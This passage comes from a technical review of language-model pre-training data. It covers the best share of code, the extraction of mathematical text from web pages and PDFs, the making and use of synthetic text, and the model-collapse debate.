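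More code improved arithmetic, but when the total amount of data was fixed, the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code. Code also made models worse at some tasks that depend on grammar, word parts, implied meaning or general knowledge. These losses also appeared when code was added without reducing the amount of text, so training on less English was not the only cause. In the fixed-total runs, code made results vary more across the multiple-choice tasks and improved the best ones, but it did not significantly change the average.

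A Google study from February 2026 found a similar split with larger shares of code. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures. They combined three sources of web text with three sets of proportions:

| Code | Web text | Curated sources, such as Wikipedia and papers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 35% | 45% | 20% |
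| 45% | 25% | 30% |

Average scores on common-sense tests fell almost steadily as the share of code rose, with a correlation of −0.86 for the smaller models and −0.98 for the larger ones (−1 would be a perfectly straight decline). The decline was especially consistent on HellaSwag and PIQA, which involve everyday physical situations. At 1 billion parameters, scores on three other common-sense tests, including one about social situations, had weak to moderate positive correlations with the share of code. After instruction training, the larger models did better on science questions when their pre-training data contained more code.

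These changes are hard to attribute to code because each increase of 10 percentage points in code came with an equal increase in curated text and a cut of 20 points in web text. The decline on tests of everyday situations could come from the reduction in web text, and the better science results from the extra papers and reference works. The correlations also measure how consistently a score changed, not by how much. Because every mixture had at least 25% code, the experiment cannot show whether some code is better than none.

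*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from many existing models and estimated that the best share of code for natural-language reasoning is 15 to 25%, close to Cohere's result. The models also differed in other ways, but the agreement between two such different methods makes a moderate share more plausible.

Zhao and colleagues obtained the most negative result by defining code more narrowly. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and separated standalone programs, with their comments removed, from material that mixes code with explanations. They trained mixture-of-experts models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed material in both cases. The models trained on the programs were much better at programming but scored 14.4% lower on mathematics on average. They scored 22.6% lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, but about the same on GSM8K, a set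 of simpler word problems. Their scores on HellaSwag and PIQA were a little over 2% lower.

This result depends on what replaced the code. Zhao and colleagues kept the total number of tokens the same, so removing the programs made room for more of everything else, including mathematics. The experiment shows that standalone programs were less useful for hard mathematics than the data that replaced them, but not that adding programs to an otherwise unchanged corpus would make a model worse at mathematics.

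### Three explanations for the value of code

Code might help because of its structure. A programmer can define a variable on one line and use it hundreds of lines later, and must close every bracket in the right order. Predicting such text could teach a model to keep track of distant and nested parts of a document.

Petty and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned their models to turn English sentences into logical formulas and tested them on sentences that combined familiar words and grammar in new ways. On the harder cases in one version of the test, the trend line in the fixed-total runs implied that accuracy was 14.7 percentage points higher with all code than with no code. Code had little effect on whether the brackets balanced, so the gain apparently came from more than learning what a formula looks like. But more code made the models worse on a similar test of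 turning active English sentences into passive ones, so the benefit may be limited to output that resembles code.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned existing models on code with different features altered. Across 3,331 experiments, damaging the code's structure generally hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, especially in mathematics and programming. Some models still did well after training on code with misleading comments, as long as the code kept its usual patterns. These results support the importance of structure more than any benefit from long-range connections. They also come from fine-tuning on up to 120,000 examples, which may work differently from pre-training on trillions of tokens.

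The evidence that code helps models connect distant parts of a text is weaker. Fu, Peng and Khot suspected this effect based on OpenAI's models, and Petty and colleagues cite work in which code training made models better at tracking how things change through a text. BigCode and JetBrains grouped files by repository, but their reports do not measure whether this improved reasoning outside programming.

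The useful part of code may instead be the explicit procedure, in which a problem is broken into steps, often with an explanation beside them. Zhao and colleagues favour this view, and suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their code included tutorials, notebooks and other mixed text. They compared models trained with and without standalone programs, but this does not test the view directly because all the models saw the mixed material.

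In a second experiment on the question, they trained a small classifier to recognise text laid out like code, used it to select clearly structured mathematical documents, and replaced part of their mathematical data with these documents. Average mathematics performance rose by 17.6%, while programming fell by only about 1%. Scores on MATH rose by 23.2%, but those on GSM8K fell by 6.3%. The selected documents had more steps than an ordinary set of mathematics problems, but they were also about five times as long and much more heavily indented, so it is unclear which of these features helped.

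Other results fit the same explanation. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15% of a code-only model's data with programming discussions and notebooks, language reasoning improved by 6.3%, but programming got 9.4% worse. Some of this gain may have come from the extra ordinary English. Waheed and colleagues found that flowcharts and pseudocode, which describes a program's steps without the syntax of a real language, could be as useful for fine-tuning as actual code. Both keep the order of the steps and the points where the program branches, so this result supports the importance of both procedures and structure.

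The simplest explanation is that developers want models that can program. There is strong evidence that training on code helps, because programming performance fell sharply when Zhao and colleagues removed code and rose steadily when Aryabumi and colleagues added it. Models that can program also have a large market. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had more than 1.3 million paying subscribers in January 2024, according to Lozhkov and colleagues. Companies have since begun to sell agents that work on whole projects, and some developers now train on records of agents at work.

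A large share of code does not guarantee good results on every programming test. Before post-training, Mellum 2 beat the seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on five of the seven programming tests that Kojic and colleagues report, although it uses only 2.5 billion parameters for each token. Olmo 3, with about 7% code in its first stage, did better on HumanEval and an extended version of it. The models differ in too many ways to attribute either result to code alone.

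Demand for programming also best explains why some developers use so much code. Code makes up about 35% of the training data for Mellum 2 and Beam, well above the 15 to 25% that seems best for reasoning in ordinary language. A higher share tends to reduce factual knowledge but still improves programming, which suits companies that sell coding tools. The best share for reasoning could differ for today's largest models. Most experiments on this question used small models and short questions, without the reinforcement learning that now teaches models to work through long problems.

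## Mathematical and scientific text

Besides code, developers have added more text about mathematics and science than any other technical data. This text is harder to collect than code, which is already plain text, because most formulas are in web pages and PDFs that standard tools read badly. Early pipelines lost many of these formulas. Since 2023, researchers have built corpora that keep them, and training on these corpora clearly improves scores on mathematics tests. There is less evidence about the effect on general knowledge, but it is mostly positive. Research papers have given disappointing results when used alone.

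### How early pipelines lost technical text

Authors usually write formulas in LaTeX, in which a half is `\frac{1}{2}`. A web page may contain this code as text between dollar signs, convert it into HTML tags called MathML, or show the formula as a picture. *OpenWebMath* (Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues, 2023) found that most LaTeX on the web depends on MathJax, a program that turns the code into a readable formula when someone opens the page. Common Crawl saves pages without running such programs, so its copies of these pages contain only the raw code, between whatever markers the site's author chose. General extraction tools often damage or delete this code. *MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Trafilatura, the extraction tool used for FineWeb, discarded MathML formulas.

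Language filters also removed mathematical text. To build the 9.5-billion-token MathPile corpus, Wang, Li and colleagues used a common classifier to keep documents with at least a 50% estimated probability of being in English. It rejected many English documents because they contained so many symbols, so the researchers had to lower the threshold to 10% for Wikipedia and Stack Exchange and 30% for arXiv. The C4 rule against curly brackets also removes mathematical text, since LaTeX uses them in most longer formulas.

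Most papers and textbooks are PDFs, which early pipelines largely ignored. A PDF stores instructions for placing each character on the page, but no reliable record of columns, paragraphs or formulas. Many of Common Crawl's copies are also incomplete, because until 2025 it cut off files at one megabyte. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) reports that truncation affected 25.6% of PDFs in one 2023 crawl, compared with about 2% of HTML pages.

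### Extraction that keeps the formulas

For its 2022 Minerva model, Google collected 17.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages by searching for the tags that surround rendered formulas. Paster and colleagues tried this on Common Crawl but found very few such tags, probably because Google has different copies of the pages. They had to search for the formulas' raw code instead.

OpenWebMath first searched each page for signs of mathematics, such as "MathJax" or a common LaTeX symbol, to avoid fully processing most of the 200 billion pages. It then read the page's MathJax settings to learn which markers enclosed formulas, and kept everything between those markers as LaTeX. It also converted MathML to LaTeX and recovered LaTeX from the web addresses and descriptions of formula images.

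A classifier then estimated whether each page was mathematical. The researchers deleted all LaTeX from a set of pages and trained the classifier to predict from the remaining words which pages had contained it. The classifier could therefore recognise mathematical pages even where formula extraction had failed. Pages with recovered formulas needed a score of 0.17 to be kept, and other pages needed 0.8. The resulting dataset, OpenWebMath, contains 6.3 million documents and 14.7 billion tokens.

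Zhou and colleagues measured how much formulas matter by rewriting them as LaTeX in the HTML before running trafilatura. They then continued training a one-billion-parameter model on mathematical pages from one crawl. Its average on five mathematics tests was 11.2 before this training, 22.0 after training on ordinary trafilatura text and 23.8 after training on text with the formulas preserved. Most of the gain came from training on mathematical pages, even with some formulas missing. However, badly converted formulas can do harm. Wang and colleagues continued training Mistral 7B, an open general model, on mathematical Wikipedia articles. Its score on MATH fell from 10.1% to 8.6% when the LaTeX was broken, but was almost unchanged at 10.0% when the LaTeX was correct. Training with correct LaTeX also raised its score on GSM8K from 47.4% to 50.0%.

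Extraction rules written for each format stop working when websites change how they display formulas. Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues at Nvidia therefore built *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) by opening each page in Lynx, a text-only browser that preserves the layout of equations and code. They then used Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, to remove menus and convert all the notation to LaTeX. To compare corpora, they took an eight-billion-parameter model already trained on 9 trillion tokens and trained it on 300 billion more, 30% of them from the corpus being tested.

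| Mathematics corpus | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebMath | 34.2 | 76.4 | 65.2 |
| MegaMath-Web | 31.6 | 78.2 | 65.4 |
| FineMath-3+ | 34.6 | 79.5 | 67.9 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 44.2 | 80.1 | 68.2 |

The new corpus had a large advantage only on MATH, which makes sense because GSM8K's word problems contain few formulas. But the corpora also differ in their filters, and the choice of cleaning model seems to matter. In a separate test on 7 million documents, the MATH score was 40.6 with Phi-4 as the cleaning model and 36.6 with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

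### DeepSeekMath's repeated search of Common Crawl

Mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, so the pages are hard to find. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the results of each search to improve the next. They trained a small classifier to distinguish 500,000 OpenWebMath pages from 500,000 random web pages, scored 40 billion pages with it and kept the highest-scoring 40 billion tokens.

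This first round missed many pages because the training examples were too similar. To find more varied ones, the researchers looked at whole websites. If the classifier had selected over 10% of a site's pages, they treated the site as mathematical and marked by hand the sections that contained mathematics, such as the questions on MathOverflow, a forum for mathematicians. They added the pages the classifier had missed in those sections to its training examples and trained it again. After four rounds, they had 35.5 million pages with 120 billion tokens. They stopped there because the third round had already found nearly 98% of this text.

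The search had stopped finding much new material, but it may not have found all the mathematics on the web. Zhou and colleagues later collected 264 billion tokens from English pages alone, although probably with looser standards. They also found that testing such classifiers on pages like their training examples can overstate their performance. On a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly accepted documents, an early version scored over 90% on such pages but 81.8% on papers, textbooks and other unfamiliar sources. More varied examples and more consistent text formatting raised the lower score to 98.8%.

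Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took the web addresses in four earlier collections, including OpenWebMath and MegaMath, and extracted about 230 million pages again, without training a new classifier. Their corpus therefore has cleaner text but cannot include pages that all the earlier searches missed.

### Reading PDFs with vision-language models

Developers can often avoid PDFs for arXiv papers because authors upload their LaTeX files. Wang and colleagues got 88% of MathPile from these files, and *ZGCM-1* used them too. Most other papers and textbooks are available only as PDFs.

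Optical character recognition (OCR) turns an image of a page into text. Recent systems do this with a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as input. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model of this kind, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on 260,000 pages, including handwriting and poor scans. The model transcribes pages in reading order, preserves equations and tables, and costs about $190 per million pages to run. The institute later drew about 13% of the data for Olmo 3's first training stage from academic PDFs.

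Hugging Face built a dataset from the PDFs in Common Crawl. Its team tried to download 303 million incomplete files again but recovered only 137 million, because many old links no longer worked. Removing exact copies and corrupted files left 1.29 billion PDFs. Running a vision-language model on all of them would have cost too much, because the model could process only about five pages a second on an H100 GPU. The team therefore trained a classifier to pick out the files that needed OCR, mostly scans, and used cheaper software for the rest. The dataset has over 3 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Nemotron-CC-Math, but it also includes government reports, manuals and other non-scientific text.

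A vision-language model can invent names, tables or entire pages, and these errors are hard to detect because they look plausible. Cheaper software seldom invents text but handles tables and formulas less well. In the team's labelled sample, only about a tenth of the complete PDFs needed OCR, so the cheaper software probably processed most of the scientific papers.

### The growth of open mathematics corpora

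| Corpus | Year | Tokens | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Pile | 2023 | 8.3 billion | arXiv, textbooks, proof libraries |
| OpenWebMath | 2023 | 14.7 billion | Web pages |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 2023 | 55 billion | OpenWebMath, arXiv, mathematical code |
| MathPile | 2023 | 9.5 billion | arXiv, with some web pages, forums and textbooks |
| FineMath-3+ | 2024 | 34 billion | Web pages |
| MegaMath | 2025 | 371.6 billion | Web pages 279.0 billion, synthetic text 64.5 billion, code 28.1 billion |
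| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 2025 | 133.3 billion | Web pages |

The largest open math corpus grew about 25-fold from OpenWebMath to MegaMath. Nemotron-CC-Math is smaller mainly because its developers kept only pages that scored at least 3 out of 5 for mathematical reasoning and suitability for school students. The corpora overlap, so adding their sizes would overstate the total supply. Companies have had more data than they released. The 120-billion-token DeepSeekMath corpus was never released, and Zhou and colleagues put the data for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math at 1 trillion tokens.

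General models now use the open corpora as well. *K2-V2* (2025) lists about 344 billion tokens of mathematics for an open general model, mostly from MegaMath. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the Ling 2.0 models, describes a mathematics corpus of web pages, textbooks, papers, code, problem collections and synthetic text.

### Effects on mathematics and general knowledge

Shao and colleagues continued training a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on different kinds of text. The table gives its scores in per cent. For these runs, they used an 89-billion-token version of their corpus from the second round of the search.

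| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 24.5 |
| 400 billion tokens of general text | 2.9 | 3.2 | 25.9 |
| 150 billion of mathematics | 20.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 |
| 400 billion of general text, then 150 billion of mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 33.1 |
| 400 billion of code, then 150 billion of mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 36.2 |
| The same code and mathematics, mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 33.5 |

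Mathematical text greatly improved the mathematics scores, and the second row shows that extra training alone does not explain this. Both tests are now easy for leading models but can still distinguish between small base models. The choice of corpus also mattered. Training for 150 billion tokens gave 11.5% on GSM8K with OpenWebMath and 23.8% with the full DeepSeekMath corpus. OpenWebMath is smaller and was repeated about 11 times, which may have lowered its score.

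The MMLU scores suggest that training on mathematics helps general knowledge, or at least does not harm it. However, guessing gives 25% on MMLU, and many of its questions are about mathematics and science. The model may have improved mostly on those, or become better at working through multiple-choice questions. The researchers' larger seven-billion-parameter model scored 54.9%, compared with 42.9% for the unfinished coding model it started from. But the finished coding model scored 49.1%, so about half of the gain might have come without the mathematics. The further training also included general web text, which would help a coding model with questions about history or law.

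In Nvidia's comparison, MMLU scores were three points higher with the best mathematics corpus than with OpenWebMath. Every run used 30% mathematics, so the comparison did not measure the effect of replacing ordinary web text with mathematics.

Training on code first also seems to help a model learn mathematics, although the gain over training on general text first was only one to three points. Mixing code and mathematics gave lower mathematics scores than training on mathematics alone, perhaps because such a small model could not learn both well at once. When the model trained on code and then on mathematics, its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 25.0% after the code stage to 12.2% after the mathematics stage.

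### The disappointing results for research papers

Early specialist models such as Minerva and Galactica relied heavily on academic text. Llemma, an open model from 2023, was trained on Proof-Pile-2. The training data for the DeepSeekMath base model was 56% mathematical web pages and only 10% arXiv papers. The model scored 36.2% on the MATH benchmark with seven billion parameters, ahead of Llemma's 25.3% with 34 billion and Minerva's 33.6% with 540 billion.

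Shao and colleagues tested the effect of research papers by training a seven-billion-parameter coding model on 40 billion tokens of arXiv text. Its score fell from 12.5% to 11.1% on MATH, from 38.1% to 35.2% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and from 21.7% to 11.9% on a test of formal proofs. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with Mistral 7B. A small amount of arXiv text lowered its MATH score from 10.1% to 7.5%, while textbooks raised it to 12.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that research papers contain a different kind of mathematics from the tests.

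Both teams trained on papers alone, whereas developers normally mix them with other text. Shao and colleagues say that papers might still be useful in a mixture or for larger models. Papers may also teach specialist knowledge that these tests do not cover, which would explain why developers such as SK Telecom still use many of them.

### Contaminated tests and a small supply

A model can score well on a test problem because the problem was in its training data. Wang and colleagues found at least 195 matches with MATH test questions in OpenWebMath and 65 with MMLU's science and mathematics questions, although many were repeats. In MathPile they found 23 and 2 matches, all without answers, and removed them. Developers often delete documents that share 10 or 13 consecutive words with a test, but this misses problems that have been reworded or given different numbers. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues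 compared meanings instead, and removed less than 0.002% of their documents, most of which came from collections that others had already checked.

*WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025) reports that only 16 of 4,027 problems in a newer test overlap with OpenWebMath. The matches the researchers inspected were standard formulas, so a match does not always give away an answer.

Problems that resemble benchmark questions are harder to deal with than exact copies. The FineMath classifier, which Nvidia used to choose its best pages, favours reasoning at middle- and high-school level. Zhou and colleagues improved their classifier by adding worked solutions to its training examples. Such filters select text that resembles GSM8K and MATH, so part of the models' improvement may come from practice on school problems. Shao and colleagues noticed that their model could not handle problems about triangles and ellipses,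 and thought their data selection might be responsible.

The supply of mathematics written by people is also small. To build a search engine, *Matlas* (2026) collected 606,000 papers from 180 leading journals and found mathematical statements in 435,000 of them. If those 435,000 papers average about 24,000 tokens, as MathPile's arXiv papers do, they contain around 10.5 billion tokens, less than OpenWebMath. *Matlas* also listed 3,300 textbooks from five major publishers but could obtain only 1,900.

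The largest mathematical web corpus, MegaMath's 279 billion tokens of web text, would make up less than 5% of Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens even if repeated four times. Some developers therefore use models to extend the supply. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) used a large Qwen model to rewrite MegaMath's web pages. The corpus for the small mathematics model in *Limite 1B* (2026) was 46% questions and answers, 19% synthetic documents and 35% filtered web pages. Models had rewritten about 40% of those web pages, so roughly a fifth of the corpus was original web pages.

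## Synthetic data: how it is made, how much is used and whether it works

Synthetic text gives developers more training data when good human writing runs short, and lets them choose the format. Models make it by rewriting web text or by writing lessons or solutions from a topic or a question. In controlled experiments, small models usually learned more from a mixture of rewritten and ordinary web pages than from ordinary pages alone. Results have been weaker for text written from a topic. Researchers have warned that models trained on other models' output could get steadily worse, but this seems to depend mostly on whether developers keep human text in the training data.

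### Four ways to make synthetic text

The most common method is rephrasing. A developer gives a language model (the generator) a web page and an instruction such as "Rewrite this in the style of an encyclopedia." Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training). The table shows what a generator might produce from an invented blog post.

| Version | Text |
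|---|---|
| Original page | Home, Recipes, Shop. So my sourdough starter stank of nail polish remover last week, lol. Turns out it was just hungry. Fed it twice a day instead of once and by Friday it was fine. 3 comments |
| Encyclopedia style | A sourdough starter may smell of nail polish remover when it is underfed. Feeding it twice a day instead of once usually removes the smell within a few days. |
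| Question and answer | Why does a sourdough starter smell of nail polish remover? It is probably underfed, and feeding it twice a day should help. |
| Mathematics problem | A baker feeds her starter 50 grams of flour twice a day. How much flour does she use in a week? She uses 2 × 50 = 100 grams a day, so she uses 7 × 100 = 700 grams a week. |

The encyclopedia version drops the menu and the chat and keeps the useful fact. It also turns one person's experience into a general rule by adding the word "usually", which nothing in the original supports. The generator had to make up the amount of flour for the mathematics problem. Rewriting can also lose detail. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Wikipedia-style rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source dataset, although the researchers capped the rewrites at 1,024 tokens.

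Turning documents into questions and answers can do more than change their format. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft did this for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. A generator identified chains of reasoning in books, scientific papers and code, then turned the main steps into questions with answers. The developers found that this text, when made well, could be far more useful for training than the original. The generator also wrote tasks that existing pieces of code would solve, and each training example put the task before the code. The developers kept only examples where code regenerated from the task closely matched the original.

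Developers generate synthetic textbooks from a topic instead of an existing document. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Meta in which a seven-billion-parameter model wrote textbooks for different audiences about random keywords from Common Crawl. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens and often included exercises. Hugging Face used a similar method for Cosmopedia, an open collection of over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories. Unlike a rephrased page, which takes most of its facts from the original page, a generated textbook can contain only what the model that wrote it has learned or made up.

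The fourth method is to have models solve problems and then check the answers. For Phi-4, Microsoft collected questions from websites and forums and generated several independent answers to each. It discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or unclear if they all differed. For the rest, it treated the most common answer as correct and used it to select worked solutions. If seven of ten attempts gave 42, for example, it would keep solutions that ended in 42. The most common answer can still be wrong, because this method only checks whether the model is consistent. Code is easier to check because developers can run it against tests.

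People still supply an important part of this data. Abdin and colleagues found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic questions, even though they often replaced the original answers with generated ones.

They also suggest why model-written solutions might be easier to learn from. A person may work out the answer elsewhere and then put it at the top of the solution. A model trained on that page has to predict the answer before seeing the working. Generated solutions usually put the steps first, because the generator writes one token at a time. The style of generated text may also help, since a model may be less likely to produce a fact in a conversation with a user if that fact appears only in forum posts.

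### How much synthetic text developers use

| Model | Pre-training tokens | Synthetic text | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, 2024) | 10 trillion | Synthetic data 40%, rewritten web pages 15%, and an unstated part of the code | At least 55% |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI, 2026) | 17 trillion, from a mix of 20 trillion | Over 8 trillion tokens generated | 40%, if all of it went into the mix |
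| Solar Open (Upstage, 2026) | 19.7 trillion | 4.5 trillion tokens generated | 23% |

The rest of Phi-4's data was filtered web pages (15%), code (20%), and academic papers, books and similar sources (10%). Its synthetic share was large because Microsoft repeated that data heavily. It trained 13.8 times on about 290 billion tokens of synthetic data and 5.2 times on the same amount of rewritten web text, but only 1.2 times on 1.3 trillion tokens of filtered web pages.

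This is far more repetition than the usual guideline of four epochs. Abdin and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by training partly trained models further for a fixed number of tokens. Some models were trained on a set of synthetic data 4 times and others 12 times, with new web pages making up the difference. The models with 12 repetitions scored higher on MMLU. This suggests that good synthetic text can remain useful over many epochs, although MMLU is more like the question-and-answer material in such text than like ordinary web pages.

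DatologyAI produced much more synthetic text for Trinity Large. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* lists 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages, about 1 trillion tokens in languages other than English and 800 billion tokens of code. The company made the code by selecting good files and having models rewrite or improve them. Most of Trinity's synthetic text therefore started as existing web pages or code in repositories.

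Upstage, a Korean company, generated text because it wanted Korean data of the same range and quality as English data, and Korean makes up only 0.8% of indexed web content. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a synthetic share of 10% for the first phase of pre-training, then 32%, 36% and 64% for the three parts of the second. The share for pre-training as a whole was 23%. In the separate mid-training stage, about 80% of the data was synthetic, much of it problems with several solutions.

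Upstage's Solar Open matched GLM-4.5's base model on a few English tests after training on about 11 trillion tokens, less than half of GLM-4.5's total. Upstage credits its synthetic data and the order of its training data. But Upstage also filtered the text more strictly in later phases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the synthetic text.

### Why the real share is probably higher

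Developers usually count as synthetic only the text they generated themselves or ordered from a supplier. But many also train on public datasets that already contain rewritten pages, such as Nemotron-CC, which is about 30% synthetic.

The looped language model paper mentioned earlier counts all 4.4 trillion tokens used from this dataset as web data. If the dataset was sampled evenly, about 1.3 trillion of those tokens were synthetic. Upstage says it used all available openly licensed datasets for Solar Open. Its figure of 4.5 trillion tokens covers the text it generated itself, so any rewritten pages in those datasets would add to the synthetic total.

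Recent web crawls also contain an unknown amount of synthetic text, because people have published a great deal of chatbot output since 2022. Developers can't reliably separate this text from human writing, so even a training mixture with no declared synthetic data is likely to contain some.

### The evidence for rephrasing

WRAP rewrites web pages in several formats and mixes the results with the originals. The WRAP paper reported that this made pre-training more than three times as fast, according to *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI's 2025 report on its own method. Maini is the first author of both papers. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the result because it sells data curation and BeyondWeb is part of its product.

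In DatologyAI's main comparison, 40% of the training tokens were synthetic and 60% came from RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. The company trained eight-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 14 tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 56.6% |
| With Cosmopedia | 58.6% |
| With Nemotron-CC's high-quality synthetic text | 61.1% |
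| With BeyondWeb | 63.7% |

The BeyondWeb model matched the RedPajama model's final score after only 23 billion tokens, which DatologyAI describes as training 7.7 times faster. But DatologyAI made BeyondWeb from carefully selected DCLM pages, while the RedPajama model was trained on only lightly filtered text. Some of the improvement may come from choosing better pages rather than rewriting them. BeyondWeb's 2.6-point lead over Nvidia's synthetic text is a fairer comparison, because Nvidia also started with pages that classifiers had rated highly.

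DatologyAI also tested whether synthetic text can replace missing human text by training one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. The training data combined a limited set of web pages with different kinds of additional text. Repeating 10 billion tokens of web text gave an average score of 45.5%. Adding model-written continuations of the web documents gave 46.2%, the same as using 20 billion unrepeated tokens of web text. Simple summaries gave 46.7%, close to Cosmopedia's 47.1%, even though the summaries came from a smaller model. BeyondWeb gave 50.4%.

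The summaries result suggests that part of the benefit comes from putting the same information into fewer words. BeyondWeb's score shows that synthetic text made with a good method can do better than fresh web text, at least in a small experiment. However, the generators had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could add knowledge that was not in the pages. DatologyAI raises this problem for the continued documents, and it may also apply to the other synthetic text.

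In a larger independent study, Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered Common Crawl with encyclopedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites and generated textbooks. They tested each kind of synthetic text at 33%, 67% and 100% of the training data, and measured the models' loss on 14 types of human-written text from the Pile and on Wikipedia articles.

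Training only on rewritten pages was no better than training on ordinary web pages. A mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web pages was much better, and at larger data budgets it reached the same loss as web pages alone 5 to 10 times as fast. Training only on synthetic textbooks was clearly worse than training on web pages, and a mixture with 67% textbooks was also worse. A mixture with 33% textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens. The web text was unfiltered, so rewriting may have done some of the cleaning that a filter would otherwise do. The gain could therefore be smaller for a developer who already filters strictly.

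The researchers then trained about 400 more models to find the best share of synthetic data. For encyclopedia-style rewrites, it was consistently around 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small experiments to 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small experiments and rose with scale. The 30% figure is approximate because this search included no mixtures between 20% and 50%. In the main study, a high synthetic share also seemed to work less well for larger models.

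In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at Hugging Face (2026) found a much higher figure. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. A model trained only on DCLM scored 13.8. Models trained on mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text all scored higher, and the best scores, about 16.8, came at 60% to 80%.

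The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary human writing, which favours training on such writing. Niklaus and colleagues used tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, many of them made up of questions. Their synthetic text consisted of tables with questions, worked problems, lists of frequently asked questions and tutorials. They warn that better training data is not the same as data in the format of the tests. In one comparison, the table format raised the score on a single reading test by 18.7 points, which alone would add about 1.6 points to a 12-test average.

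Both studies found that mixing works better than using synthetic text alone. The table gives Niklaus and colleagues' scores for four formats.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| FAQs | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Adding web text mostly improved scores on tests of everyday common sense. The synthetic formats still scored slightly lower than DCLM on two of these tests, HellaSwag and PIQA.

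Niklaus and colleagues also tried two simple instructions from the BeyondWeb report, to summarise a page and to continue it. Neither gave a higher score than DCLM. DatologyAI had used these instructions as baselines for its own method, so this was not a test of the full BeyondWeb recipe.

Rewriting can make pages that a filter would reject worth training on, which could extend the supply of usable web text. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on good web pages scored 11.8, and one trained on half good pages and half rewritten poor pages scored 13.0. DatologyAI similarly gained 3 percentage points by rewriting the poor half of a mixture. Both teams got even better results when they rewrote good pages.

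The generator can be quite small. Kang and colleagues got better results with an 8-billion-parameter generator than with a 3-billion one, but no further gain from one with 70 billion. DatologyAI saw little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters, and Niklaus and colleagues saw little beyond 1 billion, except with one complicated instruction. These results make it less likely that the benefit comes mainly from copying a stronger model's knowledge. A smaller generator also needs less computing. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 H100 GPU-hours, while REWIRE, an earlier project, needed about 352,000 GPU-hours to produce 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter generator.

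### The argument that models will collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the best-known warning about synthetic text. Their argument has four steps:

1. Models write a growing part of the text on the web, and developers will train later models on it.
2. A model learns from a limited sample, so it misses some rare facts and expressions. The limits of the network and of the training method add further errors.
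3. The text that this model writes therefore contains less rare material than the human text did.
4. The next model learns from that text and has no way to recover what is missing, so the losses build up with each generation.

Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain fact, and each model trains on a million documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

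If later models train only on the previous model's text, the fact is permanently lost. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare material "early collapse". In "late collapse", the output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original data. They proved this for a simple case in which each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous one. The curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero.

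They also fine-tuned a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, and fine-tuned the next model on that dataset. Over several generations, the models got worse at predicting the original articles and started to produce text that the first model would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

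The main reply to the model collapse argument builds on that last result. In that argument, each generation's text replaces the text before it, but Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the web normally accumulates. They trained small models from scratch on 470 million tokens of children's stories, had each model write an equally large set, and repeated the process. The loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones.

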